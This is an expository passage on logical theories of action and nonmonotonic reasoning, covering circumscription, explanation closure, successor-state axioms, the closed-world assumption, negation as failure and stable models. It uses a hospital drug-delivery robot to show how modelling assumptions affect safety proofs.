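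On the ward, a technician might lock the robot's wheels before repairing it. The modeller wants to prove that the robot then stays put, but in one minimal model the lock inexplicably fails and the robot can still drive. Minimisation allows this model however reliable the lock is, because a working lock would create an obstacle to driving, and assuming that the lock fails avoids that obstacle.

Thielscher's repair is to treat "this action is blocked" as a fluent. By default, the fluent is false in the initial situation. After that it changes only if something causes it to change, and otherwise it persists like any other fact. For the potato, the causal laws form a chain:

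inserting a potato → potato in the pipe → pipe clogged → starting the engine blocked

The theory compares models only by their abnormalities in the initial situation. The intended model has none, while the anomalous model starts with an overly heavy potato and a blocked insertion. The intended model is therefore preferred, and it follows that the engine won't start. The blocked start doesn't count against the intended model, because the potato caused it. The same approach solves the case of the drawer that frees itself, since a jam now lasts until something clears it.

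This also works when an action has an uncertain effect. In another of Thielscher's examples, the driver parks in a neighbourhood where somebody sometimes puts potatoes in tailpipes. Waiting there may lead to a clogged pipe, and the theory correctly leaves open whether the engine will start afterwards. A method that assumes that every unproven obstacle is absent, as Shoham's earlier proposal does, would wrongly predict that the engine starts. The case is similar when a robot leaves a patient's drug unattended in a corridor, because the modeller knows that the drug could be stolen even if nobody has reported a theft.

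Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, built a planner on this theory. It assumes that nothing unlisted will go wrong and monitors each action. If an action fails, the planner looks for a default whose withdrawal would explain the failure, trying the likeliest explanations first, and then makes a new plan. To limit the search, it looks only for explanations that withdraw a single default, which the researchers consider sufficient in most cases. It may therefore be unable to explain a failure that involves two faults. The planner also has to observe that something went wrong. If the hospital robot opens its drawer beside a sleeping patient and records a delivery, it doesn't observe the failure.

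The repair works only if the modeller lists the causes correctly. If the modeller doesn't state that locking the wheels prevents driving, the theory will imply that the robot can still drive. Strass and Thielscher (2009), in *Simple Default Reasoning in Theories of Action*, later added defaults that depend on the current state, and again had to handle how the defaults interact with the treatment of non-change.

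### Finding anomalous models

A theory with anomalous models is usually consistent, so a consistency check won't detect them. Hanks and McDermott found theirs by writing a story with an obvious ending and checking whether the axioms implied it. A modeller can do the same with short sequences of actions on the ward, especially ones in which a step does nothing of interest (load, wait, deliver) or one action disables another (lock, then drive).

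When a theory has an unintended minimal model, the program usually fails to reach the expected conclusion. It answers "unknown", or derives only that one of two things happened. The modeller can then ask for a minimal model in which the expected ending doesn't occur, list its abnormalities and look for a cause of each. The unloaded gun and the failing lock are abnormalities with no cause. No general procedure can determine how many minimal models a theory has, but a program can list them all when the theory covers only a few patients and a short plan.

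These tests don't reveal obstacles the modeller forgot. If the modeller never thought of jammed drawers, the theory predicts a successful delivery, which is what the modeller expects, so the test passes.

### Probabilities instead of defaults

The modeller could also replace defaults with a probability for each obstacle. McCarthy objected in *Missionaries and Cannibals* that people settle on the normal case first. His objection is about the sample space, the set of outcomes that share the probability, which doesn't contain bridges and sea monsters until somebody thinks of them. He concluded that even somebody who knew the relevant probabilities would need a way to infer the normal situation from the stated facts. He thought the same was true of fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth.

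A probabilist can reply that the sample space can cover the sea monster without naming it, by including a single outcome, "the delivery fails for a reason not on the list". If 40 of the last 2,000 deliveries failed for unlisted reasons, the hospital can estimate the chance at 2 per cent. This is a good answer for routine deliveries on a ward that doesn't change much, but a weaker one for a new ward or for failures too rare to have happened yet. The hospital also needs some description of a normal delivery before it can count the failures, which is roughly what McCarthy was asking for.

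Defaults can fail when many small risks add up to a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible obstacles, each independently present in one in 1,000 deliveries. It seems reasonable to assume that any particular obstacle is absent, and a default theory combines these assumptions into the conclusion that all 1,000 are absent. But the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This is a form of the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose although one must win.

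Neufeld and Horton (2013), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, note that many writers have found the lottery paradox in default logics, and they describe a similar problem with proof by cases. What is reasonable to conclude from "A or B" may differ from what is reasonable to conclude from A alone or from B alone. Some invented delivery records show how this can happen:

| Conditions | Deliveries | Late |
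|---|---|---|
| Wet floor and crowded lift | 8 | 8 |
| Wet floor only | 6 | 0 |
| Crowded lift only | 6 | 0 |

Of the 14 deliveries with a wet floor, 8 were late, as were 8 of the 14 with a crowded lift. "Late" is therefore the better guess in either case. But of the 20 deliveries with a wet floor or a crowded lift, only 8 were late, so "on time" is the better guess if you know only that at least one condition holds. Reiter's logic can represent this difference, according to Neufeld and Horton, but some other default formalisms can't.

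McCarthy is probably right that a planner needs defaults to produce a plan in reasonable time. But the lottery calculation is a serious objection to treating the plan's success as proved, because minimisation lets the planner conclude "no obstacles" as firmly from a list of 1,000 possible obstacles as from a list of ten. A hospital could use defaults to make the plan and counts of past failures to decide whether to rely on it.

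### A conjecture among the premises

McCarthy wrote that in a puzzle circumscription "seems to be a rule of inference", because by the usual convention nothing relevant exists beyond what follows from the text and common knowledge. If six people really turned up at a river bank and posed the problem, he wrote, one would treat the result of circumscription as a hypothesis about the real river, because "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

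Suppose the hospital wants to prove that the robot stops within a metre of receiving a stop command. The modeller lists worn brakes, a wet floor and an excessive load as obstacles, records that none of them is present, and uses circumscription to conclude that nothing prevents the robot from stopping. The rest of the proof may be valid, but it relies on the conjecture that the list is complete. The certificate should therefore state that the robot stops within a metre *provided that nothing except those three obstacles can prevent it*. A technician can inspect the brakes and the floor, but no single inspection can rule out all other obstacles.

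Such a certificate can also become invalid, because circumscription is nonmonotonic. If a nurse records that the robot's receiver loses its signal near the scanner, and the modeller adds this as an obstacle, last week's proof may no longer hold even though the robot hasn't changed. The hospital therefore needs to record which defaults each certificate used and rerun the proof whenever a new fact could affect one of them.

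## Stating what an action changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose the hospital robot can drive to a bed, load a drug, deliver it, discard it or wait. The world model has eight fluents, such as which drugs are in the tray, which bed the robot is at and whether Ana is awake. The effect axioms cover what each action changes, but they don't imply that penicillin is still in the tray after the robot has driven to a bed. The modeller can add this as a *frame axiom*:

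InTray(d, s) → InTray(d, result(drive(p), s))

Driving doesn't wake Ana either, and that requires another axiom. McCarthy and Hayes fixed their telephone example with axioms of this kind, but complained that n actions and m fluents might require mn of them. The robot would need up to 5 × 8 = 40 axioms, and a model with 50 actions and 200 fluents would need up to 10,000.

Minimising abnormality was meant to avoid listing everything that each action leaves unchanged, but in the Yale shooting problem it allowed a model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Another way to shorten the list is to organise it by fluent (a property that can change over time) instead of by action, stating which actions change each fluent.

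### Listing the causes of each change

Andrew Haas proposed in 1987 that for each kind of change, the modeller should list the actions that can bring it about. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, named these lists *explanation closure* axioms and developed the method. His first example is a robot that walks from one place to another while holding an object B. The closure axiom is:

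Holding(x, s) ∧ ¬Holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

Under the closure axiom, the robot stops holding something only if it puts it down or drops it. If the robot no longer held B after the walk, the walk would have to be the same action as putting B down or dropping it. But the theory also has axioms that make actions with different names distinct, so the robot still holds B.

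The same axiom implies that the robot keeps hold of B while painting a wall or waiting. Closure axioms save space because only a few actions change any given fluent, whereas each action leaves most fluents alone. The ward needs 16 closure axioms, two for each fluent (one for its becoming true and one for its becoming false), but could need 80 frame axioms to cover both directions. Schubert argued that closure axioms need be no more than a constant factor longer than the effect axioms. He admitted that this depends on how people naturally describe a domain, and that he couldn't make it fully precise.

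This approach uses only classical logic, and it is enough to handle the Yale shooting story. Schubert (1994), *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, includes an axiom that a gun becomes unloaded only if somebody fires it, unloads it or spins it. Waiting is none of these, so the model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait violates the axiom.

Schubert also had to state that nobody did anything else between the loading and the shot, and he thought it a mistake to leave this to a default. If the story adds that another action either did or did not take place in between, a reader is no longer sure that the gun is loaded. But the added sentence is a tautology, and no reasonable logic would withdraw a conclusion because of one. The reader had been relying on the convention that storytellers mention everything relevant, and in a formal theory that assumption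 has to be a premise.

Closure axioms can also leave a question open where minimisation gives a wrong answer. Suppose the robot drops a glass vial. A dropped object breaks if it is fragile, but nobody has recorded whether this vial is. With the closure axiom that an object breaks only if the robot drops it, the theory correctly implies neither that the vial broke nor that it didn't. Schubert pointed out that the versions of circumscription current at the time, which minimise abnormality or causal influence, would imply that the vial is intact, and therefore that it was never fragile. The closure axiom also implies that if a vial was intact before an unknown action and broken after it, the action was a drop.

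In *Explaining Explanation Closure*, Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas replied that circumscription itself wasn't at fault. Their system, PMON, minimises only the set of fluents that each action may influence, and does so before taking the observations into account. It leaves the breakage open too, and generates the closure axioms automatically from the action descriptions. They also questioned Schubert's contrast between monotonic and nonmonotonic methods, since a modeller who writes a closure axiom by hand has already made the assumption that circumscription would make. This seems right, though a handwritten axiom has the advantage that an auditor can read it.

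### Successor-state axioms and regression

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, showed how to generate closure axioms from effect axioms when the effect axioms are complete. Write F⁺(a, s) for the condition under which action a makes the fluent F true in situation s, and F⁻(a, s) for the condition under which it makes F false. The effect axioms are:

F⁺(a, s) → F(result(a, s))

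F⁻(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s))

The completeness assumption is that F changes in no other way, which gives two closure axioms:

¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s)) → F⁺(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s)) → F⁻(a, s)

Together, these four sentences are equivalent to a single *successor-state axiom*, provided that no action makes F both true and false at once:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ F⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬F⁻(a, s))

F holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it already held and the action doesn't make it false. For the left-to-right direction, suppose F holds after a. If F was false before, the closure axiom for becoming true implies F⁺(a, s). If F was true before, F⁻(a, s) must be false, because otherwise the effect axiom would have made F false. For the right-to-left direction, F⁺(a, s) implies that F holds after a. If instead F held before and F⁻(a, s) is false, F still holds, because by the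 other closure axiom F stops holding only if F⁻(a, s) is true.

For the robot's tray, assume that loading always works and that a drug leaves the tray only if the robot discards it or delivers it at the right bed:

InTray(d, result(a, s)) ↔ a = load(d) ∨ (InTray(d, s) ∧ a ≠ discard(d) ∧ ¬∃p (a = deliver(d, p) ∧ AtBed(p, s)))

Similar axioms cover the robot's position and what each patient has received:

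AtBed(p, result(a, s)) ↔ a = drive(p) ∨ (AtBed(p, s) ∧ ¬∃q a = drive(q))

Received(p, d, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = deliver(d, p) ∧ AtBed(p, s) ∧ InTray(d, s)) ∨ Received(p, d, s)

These axioms allow *regression*, which turns a question about the future into one about the present. Each step replaces a fluent with the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom, which refers only to the situation one action earlier. Suppose the robot is about to drive to Dev's bed and deliver penicillin. Will Dev have received penicillin afterwards? Let S1 be the situation after the drive. Regressing over the delivery gives:

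(AtBed(Dev, S1) ∧ InTray(penicillin, S1)) ∨ Received(Dev, penicillin, S1)

Regressing over the drive makes AtBed(Dev, S1) true, because the robot has just driven there. The drive changes neither the tray nor what Dev has received, so the question becomes:

InTray(penicillin, S0) ∨ Received(Dev, penicillin, S0)

Dev will have received penicillin if and only if it is in the tray now or he has already had some. The hospital can check both conditions before the robot moves. Reiter proved that this kind of reasoning, called regression, is sound and complete.

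The "if and only if" makes omissions riskier. Suppose the modeller forgets that a patient can also take a drug from an open tray. With effect axioms alone, the theory can't prove that Dev has not received penicillin, so the omission makes the model less useful but not false. With the successor-state axiom, the theory proves that he hasn't received it unless the robot delivered it, which may be false.

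The completeness assumption can fail even in a simple domain. A robot that goes next to a window may also end up next to a second window beside it, depending on where it stops. Schubert suggested imagining a sniper across the street, with the blinds drawn on the chosen window and open on the other. A successor-state axiom built from the single effect "going next to x puts the robot next to x" would imply that the robot isn't next to the open window. On the ward, the same kind of axiom would wrongly imply that a robot parked at Ana's bed is out of Ben's reach.

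Schubert therefore kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate. His closure axiom for the windows is that the robot comes to be next to x only if it goes next to something that isn't remote from x. This doesn't settle whether the robot is next to the second window, but still implies that it isn't next to a distant door.

Schubert also used closure axioms to make STRIPS, a fast early planning system, safer. STRIPS updates the facts that an action is listed as changing and assumes that all others persist. In Schubert's version, each closure axiom picks out the facts that the latest action might have changed. The program briefly tries to prove that each of these facts changed or that it didn't, and marks the fact as questionable if it can prove neither. In the example, the program keeps the fact that the robot is away from the door but marks as questionable whether the robot is still away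 from the second window. Schubert expected this method to be nearly as fast as STRIPS in most domains, though he proved it only for a special case.

### Events outside the model

Suppose the robot loads penicillin and waits in the corridor, where a nurse takes the drug out of the tray. The model has no action for a nurse removing a drug, so it still implies that the penicillin is in the tray. If a sensor then reports an empty tray and the program adds this to the theory, the theory becomes contradictory and its proofs cannot be trusted. If the theory had assumed only by default that drugs stay put, the report would have overridden that assumption. Schubert accepted that a system using closure axioms needs a separate method for revising its premises when they turn out to be false.

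A closure axiom can also imply far more than the modeller intended. In Schubert's robot world, an object changes location only if the robot walks and the object is either the robot or something it is carrying. This implies that nothing anywhere changes location while the robot picks up a box. That is reasonable for a laboratory with one robot, but false for a hospital, where other people and things are moving at the same time.

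The modeller might add the nurse to the list of causes, so that a drug can leave the tray if the robot delivers it, the robot discards it or the nurse takes it. This makes the axiom true but doesn't settle where the drug is. In Schubert's example, he could list theft as one way to lose the bus fare in his pocket, but knowing that he waited for a bus doesn't rule out that somebody robbed him while he waited. To prove that the penicillin is still in the tray, the theory also needs a premise that the nurse didn't take it.

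If the second agent's actions are known, the modeller can include them in the plan. In another of Schubert's examples, a man walks across a room while a robot picks up a box containing a cat and carries it elsewhere. To show that the cat is still ginger, Schubert treated the two agents' activities as one composite action. The cat's colour changes only if this action includes painting or dyeing the cat. Its parts are two walks and a pickup, so the colour stays the same. It took Schubert much longer to prove that the cat arrives with the robot, because he first had to show that the man and the robot don't get in each other's way.

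If nobody knows what the nurse will do, the modeller can allow her actions at every step, perhaps with limits on what she can do, and try to prove the property for every possible order of events. This accounts for uncertainty about when the listed actions happen, but not for actions that nobody has listed. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list the restriction to known actions, with no hidden or unnamed events, among the limitations of the basic situation calculus.

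In his later paper, Schubert argued that a closure axiom requires only practical certainty, not omniscience, and that people often have such certainty about one room over a short period. Planners can also make the assumption true, for instance by arranging to be the only agent present. This is probably the best defence of closure axioms in safety work, because a hospital can fit a lock to the tray so that only the robot can open it. The axiom then describes a property that somebody built and can test. The defence is much weaker for an open tray in a corridor. Schubert mentioned a prankster who hides in a closet and repaints a wall, and he recommended probabilities for unpredictable surroundings, where, for example, a penny on the pavement will probably still be there tomorrow but a dollar bill probably won't.

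### Laws that link fluents

Actions also have many indirect effects, which result from *state constraints*, laws that hold in every situation. One of Schubert's is that an object is always in the same place as whatever carries it. In his example, a robot picks up a box with a cup in it and walks away. The theory implies that the cup moves too, although no effect axiom for walking refers to cups. It also implies that the box keeps its colour and that a doormat elsewhere doesn't move. If a video camera was at the robot's starting point, the theory doesn't determine where the camera ends up, because it may be attached to the robot.

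A state constraint can also prevent an action. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot arm that tries to move a block to a place already occupied by another. The move may fail because two objects can't be in the same place. But a powerful arm might knock the other block aside, and then the move succeeds and the same constraint produces a ramification. Similarly, an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, but this constraint doesn't determine whether a potato in the tailpipe stops the car from starting or shoots out when it starts. Ginsberg and Smith note that a potato would surely not stop a much more powerful engine, such as the space shuttle's.

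If the modeller lists everything that blocks each move, the list grows quickly. With ten blocks, any of the other nine can block each one, which makes 90 cases. The rules also become more complicated if some blocks are joined. Block A can move to B's place if B is joined to A and moves with it, unless a third block C is in B's way. Ginsberg and Smith instead had the modeller name, for each action, the constraints that can block it. The program works out the result of the action without these constraints and then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action is impossible. Joined blocks need no special rules, because the program has already moved B by the time it checks.

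Suppose the robot's tray has room for one drug. A modeller can treat this constraint as blocking any further loading while the tray is full, or as producing a ramification, where loading penicillin pushes the paracetamol already there onto the floor. If the modeller wrongly chooses the blocking version, drugs never end up on the floor in the model, so a proof from it doesn't cover the case where a patient picks one up.

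Lin and Reiter's *State Constraints Revisited* (1994) addresses both roles of constraints in the situation calculus and uses circumscription to define what counts as a solution to the frame and ramification problems. McIlraith's *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (1997) identifies weaknesses in this definition. There may be no minimal model, or several, including unintended ones, and no procedure is guaranteed to turn the definition into explicit axioms.

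McIlraith's example is the water system of a power plant. A pump fills a container called the header, and one constraint is that if the power supply and the pump both work and the pump is on, water enters the header. At first everything works, the pump is off and no water is entering. An operator then turns the pump on. If the theory keeps changes to a minimum, there are three minimal models:

| | Power supply | Pump | Water enters the header |
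|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | works | works | yes |
| Power-fault model | faulty | works | no |
| Pump-fault model | works | faulty | no |

Each model has one change besides the pump being on, so minimising change rules out neither. But turning on a pump normally makes water flow without breaking the power supply.

McIlraith's solution uses the direction of the arrow in the constraint. In classical logic, "if the pump is on and everything works, water enters" is equivalent to "if the pump is on, the power supply works and no water enters, the pump is faulty". McIlraith lets a constraint change only the fluent on the right of its arrow. The modeller wrote the water constraint in the first form, so it can start the flow of water but can't create a fault. A fluent changes only through its effect axioms and the constraints that have it on the right. This is another completeness assumption,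 and it leaves only the intended model.

An automatic procedure then compiles the constraints and effect axioms into successor-state axioms. It works only if the fluents can be arranged in layers so that each fluent depends only on fluents in lower layers. The word "sometimes" in the title refers to this restriction.

McIlraith's method handles constraints that block actions separately, using Lin and Reiter's results to compile them into preconditions. Regression can produce such preconditions. For example, if the one-drug limit blocks loading, drug d can be loaded only if the tray would hold no other drug afterwards. Regressing this condition over the load action gives the precondition that the tray holds no other drug now. The method finds preconditions that follow from stated constraints, so the modeller has less to write, but it can't find an obstacle that no constraint covers.

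In *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, McCain and Turner build causation into the logic. In their theory, a change has to be caused and not merely implied, and causal laws can express both kinds of constraint. The modeller still has to know what causes what. A constraint such as "no water enters while the pump is off" describes which situations can occur, and engineers can often get it from a manual or measurements, but identifying the causes requires knowing how the machine works.

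### When the description itself has to change

The same choice arises in recent work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts combined with logical definitions. In *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026) describe an action by the facts it deletes and inserts, and leave the indirect effects to a logical reasoner. They prove that the indirect effects are exactly what the updated graph entails. A derived fact disappears only if the action removes at least one fact from every set of stated facts that supports it, so deleting the derived fact directly has no effect.

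The reasoner detects when the inserted facts contradict the definitions, but it can't determine what should happen next. Suppose that nothing can belong to both class A and class B, that an object belongs to A, and that an action puts it in B. Sharafi and Shahbazi show that replacing the old fact and refusing the action are equally compatible with the definitions. They conclude that the modeller has to write a policy for the domain into the rules. When a sealed vial is opened, for example, the new fact should replace the old one. But if a dose reserved for Ana is about to be reserved for Ben, the system should probably refuse, even though a contradiction detector would treat both cases identically.

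Their software can also search for sequences of actions that end in a chosen contradiction. This helps debug a world model, since it can reveal a missing deletion or precondition before anyone relies on a proof. It can't reveal an omission that never leads to a contradiction, such as leaving out a visitor who hands out drugs.

The set of actions can change as well. Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, studies software agents that gain or lose tools while they run. A calculator tool, for example, comes with new actions, new causal laws and its own stored data. Ji puts these in a module and treats loading or unloading a module as an action. When an agent loads a module, the old description determines whether the step is possible and what its direct effects are, while the state constraints of the new description apply to the resulting state. Loading a module can therefore change existing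 facts indirectly, before the agent has used any of the module's tools.

Ji gives conditions under which adding a module preserves existing behaviour, and others under which the order of loading two modules doesn't affect the result. Unloading a module and loading it again may not restore the earlier state. For finite systems, allowing modules to change doesn't make planning harder in the worst case. Ji also compares the models with recorded runs of three real agent systems, including OpenHands.

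A closure axiom is especially vulnerable to this kind of change. If an upgrade gives the hospital robot an arm that can lift drugs out of its tray, the axiom "A drug leaves the tray only through delivery or discarding" becomes false, although nobody has edited it. The hospital then has to repeat any proof that used the axiom, unless it can show that the upgrade satisfies conditions like Ji's. Even then, the proof covers only modules that somebody has described.

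### Proving that harm never happens

To prove the robot's allergy specification, assume that its program delivers a drug only to patients who aren't allergic to it, and that allergies never change. The proof is by induction on the sequence of actions. At the start, nobody has received anything, so the specification holds. Now suppose it holds in situation s, and that patient p receives drug d as a result of the next action. By the closure axiom for Received, that action was a delivery of d to p. The program makes such a delivery only if p isn't allergic to d, so the specification still holds.

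The theory needs the closure axiom because the effect axioms imply that a delivery gives a patient a drug but don't rule out that waiting does too. Without the closure axiom, the theory has models in which Dev receives penicillin while the robot is charging in the basement.

The proof doesn't use the effect axioms, so it would be just as valid if half of all deliveries failed. It does require a complete list of the ways a patient can receive a drug, because a missing entry can make the theorem false in the actual ward. An extra entry is less dangerous. If the modeller lists visitors as a possible source of drugs, the proof fails until somebody justifies a premise about visitors or narrows the specification to drugs that the robot hands over.

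Broad categories make a complete list of actions more plausible. Schubert suggested grouping actions by type, since running, walking, crawling and hopping are all ways to travel without a machine. It is hard to list every action that could get penicillin to Dev, but the drug must come from the robot, the staff, a visitor, another patient or Dev himself, unless some other machine delivers it. The proof then needs a guarantee for each category, and for visitors the hospital may have only a locked tray and a sign.

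Schubert thought that closure axioms come naturally to people, who can immediately explain most familiar changes. For example, if the grass is wet, then it rained, the sprinkler was on, dew formed, or snow melted. He added that this "just about covers the most likely explanations", and that such everyday lists sometimes fail. Listing the likely causes is enough for a plan that the robot can revise, but proving that harm never happens requires listing the unlikely ones too. The hospital can at least check its list against past incident reports, since a single wrong dose that fits none of the listed causes shows that the axiom is false.

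## Deciding what a missing fact means

The proof that nobody receives a harmful drug depends on the robot's program delivering a drug only to patients who aren't allergic to it. To follow that rule, the robot has to establish that a patient is *not* allergic, but the hospital's table lists only the allergies that patients have. The modeller therefore has to decide what a missing row means.

### The closed-world assumption

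Reiter (1977) named the closed reading and gave it its first precise definition in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a report that appeared as a book chapter the next year. His first example was a flight missing from an airline's database, much like the one from Detroit to Bologna.

His main example has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and a table with four facts. Teacher a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The natural answer to "Who does not teach B?" is {c, d}, but in classical logic the answer is the empty set. A teacher belongs in the answer only if the database entails that this teacher doesn't teach B, and the four positive facts don't entail that for any teacher. Getting {c, d} from classical logic would require adding negative facts. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible teacher-student pairs, so the full list needs eight of them. A hospital ward with four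 patients and 500 drugs has 2,000 patient-drug pairs, nearly all of them negative.

The closed-world assumption supplies the negative facts automatically. For every basic fact P(t) that the database DB does not entail, it adds ¬P(t):

DB ∪ {¬P(t) : DB does not entail P(t)}

With these additions, the answer to the query becomes {c, d}. A fact is assumed false only if it cannot be proved, so being absent from the table is not enough. In another of Reiter's examples, anyone who supplies a part also supplies its subparts. The database therefore entails that Acme supplies a certain widget, although no row lists it, and that fact is not assumed false. Nobody has to write out the added facts. For a simple query like the one about teachers, a program can look up who teaches B and remove them from the list of teachers.

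Reiter warned that this convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". He wrote that the convention would not be permissible if nobody knew whether a teaches C. He thought most applications met the condition. The allergy table does not, because nobody has interviewed Dev. The closed-world assumption still adds ¬Allergic(Dev, penicillin), so the robot may bring him the drug.

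Closing the table also makes some evidence useless. Reiter proved that, for a large class of databases, purely negative statements don't affect closed-world answers. If the nurse records that Ben is not allergic to penicillin, the answer for Ben doesn't change, and it is the same as the answer for Dev, who has no such record. Interviewing Dev and finding no allergy wouldn't change what the robot does.

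### Closing a table that contains "or"

Suppose the nurse wrote that Ben or Cora is allergic to penicillin, but a coffee stain hides which. The database now entails "Ben is allergic or Cora is allergic" without entailing either half, so the closed-world assumption adds that neither is allergic. This contradicts the note, and a contradictory database entails every statement, including that every delivery is safe. Reiter's own example was the one-line database "Pa or Pb".

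He proved that this can't happen in a consistent *Horn* database. A Horn sentence, written as a list of alternatives, has at most one positive alternative. Plain facts are Horn. So are rules with a single positive conclusion, such as "if a patient is allergic to penicillin, the patient is allergic to amoxicillin", and bans, such as "no drug is both in the tray and in the pharmacy". The nurse's note has two positive alternatives, so it isn't Horn.

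The closed-world assumption can't make a consistent Horn database contradictory. The basic facts that are true in every model of such a database themselves form a model, in which the facts the database entails are true and all others are false. Every negative fact that the assumption adds is true in this model, so the enlarged database still has a model. The nurse's note has no such model, because one of its models makes only Ben allergic and another only Cora. No allergy is true in both, and the note would be false if nobody were allergic.

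The theorem guarantees only consistency, so a closed table can still lead to false conclusions. The original allergy table is Horn, so closing it produces no contradiction even if Dev has a severe allergy that the table omits.

Minker (1982), in *On Indefinite Databases and the Closed World Assumption*, generalised the rule to databases that contain "or". His version adds ¬P(t) only if P(t) is false in every model that is minimal in all predicates at once. With the stained note, Ben is allergic in one minimal model and Cora in another, so the rule adds nothing about either of them. This avoids the contradiction, but the rule still adds that Dev isn't allergic, so it would miss an allergy that was never recorded. Minker's rule is more cautious than circumscription, which would also imply that Ben and Cora aren't both allergic.

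### How Prolog concludes that something is false

The closed-world assumption refers to everything that can't be proved, and in general no program can determine what that is. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, analysed a more practical rule, under which a program infers "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works in this way. A Prolog version of the delivery rule is:

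MayGive(p, d) ← Ordered(p, d), not Allergic(p, d)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Suppose a doctor has ordered penicillin for Dev, and someone asks whether the robot may give it to him. Prolog proceeds as follows:

1. It matches the question with the rule, setting p to Dev and d to penicillin.
2. It looks for Ordered(Dev, penicillin) and finds the doctor's order.
3. To evaluate "not Allergic(Dev, penicillin)", it starts a separate search for a proof that Dev is allergic.
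4. The only allergy on file is Ana's, which doesn't match, and no rule offers another route. The search ends in failure.
5. Because the search failed, "not Allergic(Dev, penicillin)" succeeds, and the answer is yes.

If Dev had a row in the table, the search in step 3 would succeed, the negated condition would fail, and the answer would be no.

Prolog can conclude that a fact is false only if its search for a proof finishes. Suppose the modeller adds that a patient who is allergic to a drug is allergic to every related drug, and that penicillin and amoxicillin are related to each other. To prove that Dev is allergic to penicillin, Prolog now tries to prove that he is allergic to amoxicillin, which leads it back to penicillin, and so on forever. The closed-world assumption makes both allergies false because neither can be proved, but Prolog never gives an answer. A programmer who stops the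 search after two seconds and counts the timeout as "not allergic" lets the robot deliver penicillin on the basis of an unfinished search.

Variables cause a different error. Suppose a warning should appear if any patient has no wristband:

Warning ← not Wristband(p), Patient(p)

Only Ana has a wristband. Prolog takes the conditions from left to right, so it first searches for anyone with a wristband. It finds Ana, so the negated condition fails and no warning appears, although three patients lack wristbands. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) describes the same fault with a program about positive numbers and concludes that Prolog is not "sound". Clark's remedy was to apply negation as failure only when every variable already has a value. Here the modeller can put Patient(p) first, so that Prolog checks the patients one at a time.

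### Turning "if" into "if and only if"

Clark also explained what negation as failure means in classical logic. Reiter, in *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)* (1982), illustrates the idea with two blocks. Block A is on the table and block B is on A, so the facts about "on" amount to:

(x = A ∧ y = table) ∨ (x = B ∧ y = A) → On(x, y)

Nothing here rules out a third object on top of B. Clark's *completion* adds the converse, so that the arrow points both ways:

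On(x, y) ↔ (x = A ∧ y = table) ∨ (x = B ∧ y = A)

Since B is neither A nor the table, nothing is on B. Reiter proved that circumscribing a predicate implies its completion if each sentence of the theory, in a standard form, has at most one positive occurrence of that predicate. In the robot's drawer example, circumscribing Ab therefore implied that a jam was the only obstacle. Reiter later used completion to obtain successor-state axioms from effect axioms.

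The completion of the original allergy table is:

Allergic(p, d) ↔ p = Ana ∧ d = penicillin

If Dev and Ana are different people, it follows that Dev is not allergic. An auditor can read this sentence and object to it, which is harder to do with a conclusion drawn from a failed search.

Clark showed that negation as failure is sound with respect to the completion, meaning that it yields only negative facts that the completed database entails. Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs. If the completion entails that a basic fact is false, some search for a proof of that fact fails after finitely many steps, though Prolog's fixed search order may not find that search. The example of the related drugs is consistent with both results. Its completion implies only that Dev is allergic to penicillin if and only if he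 is allergic to amoxicillin. This doesn't settle whether he has either allergy, and no finite search settles it either.

If Dev is in fact allergic, though, the completion is false, and Prolog has soundly derived a false conclusion from it.

### Rules that depend on their own negation

Completion can fail when rules have negated conditions. The completion of the rule "p ← not p" is "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction. Such loops can easily arise in a large rulebook. Suppose one department writes that the robot brings a drug unless the nurse does, and another writes that the nurse brings it unless the robot does:

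RobotBrings ← not NurseBrings

NurseBrings ← not RobotBrings

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), handle loops by guessing a set of true facts and checking whether the rules reproduce it. With the rules "RobotBrings ← not NurseBrings" and "NurseBrings ← not RobotBrings", one possible guess is {RobotBrings}. The check first deletes every rule with a condition "not X" where X is in the guess, which removes the second rule. It then drops the remaining negated conditions, since the guess makes them true, so the first rule becomes the plain fact RobotBrings. This reproduces the guess, so {RobotBrings} is a *stable model*. By symmetry, so is {NurseBrings}. The rule "p ← not p" has no stable model, because guessing that p is false lets the rule derive p, and guessing that p is true deletes the only rule that could derive it.

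Gelfond and Lifschitz defined a program's meaning only when it had exactly one stable model. Answer set programming, developed later, works with all of a program's stable models. A conclusion can be accepted if it holds in at least one of them (the credulous policy) or only if it holds in every one (the sceptical policy). Well-founded semantics instead uses a third truth value, "undefined", which in this example applies to both RobotBrings and NurseBrings.

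Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, give a program that yields a different answer under each of four readings. Its rules are "a if b", "b if not c", "c if not d" and "d if not b", and the query is whether a holds.

| Reading | Is a true? |
|---|---|
| Negation as failure, as in Prolog | the search never ends |
| Well-founded semantics | undefined |
| True in at least one stable model | no |
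| True in every stable model | yes |

The program has no stable models, so a is trivially true in all of them. If a meant "the delivery is safe", the delivery would count as safe under the sceptical policy because the rules are defective. A modeller who relies on that policy should first check that at least one stable model exists.

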